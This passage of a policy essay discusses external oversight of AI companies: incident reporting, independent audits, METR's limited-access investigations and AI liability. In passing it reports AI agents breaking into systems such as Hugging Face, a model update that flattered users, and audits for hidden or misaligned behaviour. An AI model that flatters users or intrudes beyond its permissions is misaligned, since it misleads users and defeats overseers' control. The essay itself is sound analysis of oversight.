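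Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI now wants the state to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI's leaders had opposed the stricter 2024 bill. Gailmard and colleagues observe that companies sometimes seek regulation to protect themselves from competitors that are less able to afford compliance. That is a reason to examine the details of OpenAI's request, but a requirement to report near misses would be equally useful whatever its supporters' motives.

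### Auditors with access to the whole company

Incident reports are written after something has gone wrong, but auditors can look for problems beforehand. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts use confidential information to verify AI companies' safety and security claims. Auditing a model for hidden behaviour would be one part of this work. They compare their proposal with financial auditing, where a specialist reads a company's private accounts and publishes a conclusion that investors can rely on.

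The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of information, and social effects such as addiction to AI. It defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, they use more confidential information and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second, fairly soon, for those with the most advanced models. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet.

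Much external oversight checks whether a company follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice. These checks are poor at finding harms that all three overlook. In April 2025, an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI had run every required test on the update that made its model flatter users, because no policy required a test for sycophancy.

Two features of the proposal would help more. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its decisions and its staff's views, and they could change the scope of their work when something unexpected came up. An auditor who interviewed OpenAI's expert testers might have heard that the new model felt slightly off, but the managers had heard that too. The auditor would have helped only by taking the unease more seriously than the managers did and having the authority to delay the release.

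Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Companies change their models constantly, so an accurate audit can mislead people within weeks. An audit of Anthropic's hacking tests would presumably have assumed that the test machines were offline, and writing that down might have led someone to check.

Several people who helped write the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. Such organisations would gain business or influence if audits became standard. The argument for outside checks does not depend on who makes it, but they may be too optimistic about what auditors can achieve.

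### What METR was allowed to see

The evaluation group METR offers the best evidence so far of how such scrutiny works. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach over six days, and they produced a 91-page report. Anthropic then signed an agreement for METR to investigate break-ins by Anthropic's own models, which it announced in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

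METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of one section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR followed in November with a longer project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The terms of these four projects varied widely.

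| Subject | What METR could examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | Records from 18 days in June and July | The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response |
| Anthropic's break-ins | Transcripts from the incidents and from other periods; staff may share confidential information | Eight weeks at first, with an extension if both sides agree |
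| Anthropic's report on misaligned models | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The first investigation covered only 18 days, starting on 26 June, so it left out May, when OpenAI had first noticed irregular activity. The report could explain how the agents cooperated but not whether managers had ignored a warning. This was a serious omission because, as Kroll and colleagues argue, ignored warnings are common in disasters. But OpenAI had no legal duty to admit any investigators, and a narrow investigation taught the public much more than none would have.

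Anthropic's agreement, as written, looks considerably better. It was due to run until about early November unless both sides extended it. METR's October and November publications on Anthropic cover other subjects, so the public still depends mostly on Anthropic's own account of the break-ins.

In mid-October Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to its internal systems comparable to an employee's (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). In its November assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's staff had applied the same threshold and reached a more reassuring answer, and outside reviewers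 are supposed to question that kind of judgement.

Readers cannot easily tell who was right, because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence, explaining that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors also give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. Someone outside management could then check the evidence without releasing it to competitors.

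### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor that depends on a company may become reluctant to criticise it. According to *About METR*, METR is funded by donations and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest, so no AI company pays its fees. But METR relies on companies for access to models and needs an invitation for each new investigation, so a harsh report could keep it from being invited again. Its disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold suggests that it does not always yield to this pressure, though the public cannot see any criticisms an auditor withholds.

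Auditors and companies also hire from the same small group of experts. According to the notes to *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI after finishing their work on it. Another writer joined the Californian office that receives incident reports. The state office plainly needs such expertise, and none of these moves implies that anyone softened a conclusion, but they make it harder for a reader to be sure that no one did.

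Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, disclosure of financial ties, and standard contracts that stop a company from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. These measures would help, but a company could still refuse an audit. Only a legal requirement would change that, and California dropped such a requirement when it replaced the 2024 bill.

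### Liability for harms a maker could have foreseen

Courts offer another kind of external oversight. They commonly hold people responsible for harms that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and this standard works fairly well for human conduct because people understand one another. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that the standard works badly for AI. A chatbot can sound human while failing in ways no human would, so ordinary users can't be expected to predict its mistakes. Its makers could predict many of them, given time and resources, but they have the least incentive to try, because finding a danger means paying to fix it and creating evidence that they knew about it.

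Suppose finding and repairing a fault would cost a company $2 million, and leaving it alone carries a 10% chance of causing $50 million in damages. If courts make companies pay only for dangers they knew about, the company saves $2 million by never looking. If courts presume the company should have known, ignoring the fault costs $5 million on average, so finding and repairing it is cheaper.

Rane proposes that courts presume AI is less predictable than people and does not belong in decisions that could seriously hurt someone. A maker could rebut these presumptions with evidence of care, such as a published analysis of the model's full range of behaviour, or tests by independent experts on a representative sample of its actual uses. The maker would also have to open its data and code to inspection, and to review any new use of a model it had already tested. Courts would also ask whether a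 person could override the system.

A jury won't necessarily blame the person who failed to correct an AI system's mistake. In a recent lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla argued that the driver should have been watching the road and stepped in when its Autopilot software made a mistake, but the jury was not persuaded.

Rane's argument depends on what makers can foresee. She also writes that even a system's creators are unlikely to know exactly why a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, and that creators "know to expect the unexpected". Knowing that something will go wrong is much less useful than knowing what will. If that general expectation is enough for liability, makers will pay for nearly every harm, and foreseeability will no longer distinguish careful companies from careless ones. That result might still help prevent unanticipated harms, because a company that expects to pay whatever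 the cause has a reason to add spending caps and make actions reversible, as well as to run tests.

The tests she recommends also rely on representative samples, which usually miss rare harms, so a maker could honestly meet the standard and still release a dangerous product. A lawsuit also requires a person who knows that an AI system harmed them, and patients passed over by the health-care algorithm had no way to find out. A harm that costs a million people a few dollars each may never reach a court.

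### Punishment and candour

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but also a reason to write less down. If a plaintiff can use an incident report in court, the company's lawyers will want it short and vague. Arnold and Llerena describe a related danger in reporting laws. If a law requires a company to report only once it carries out a risk assessment, and doesn't specify how thorough the assessment must be, the company can avoid the duty by assessing less.

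Gailmard and colleagues favour a *safe harbour* like the one used in aviation, which would spare companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly, except in cases of wilful negligence or misconduct. A badly drafted safe harbour could leave victims without compensation. The law can prevent this by sparing a company fines for what it discloses while still letting anyone it injured sue and prove the case with evidence other than the report.

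GovAI recommends only a trial, which seems right because aviation's experience may not carry over to AI companies. Pilots who admit mistakes fear losing their licences, and aviation's system removes that fear almost completely. AI companies also fear losing customers, embarrassing their investors and revealing something useful to competitors. A safe harbour doesn't address those three fears. Confidential reporting would help with all of them, but it would also keep the evidence from outside researchers.
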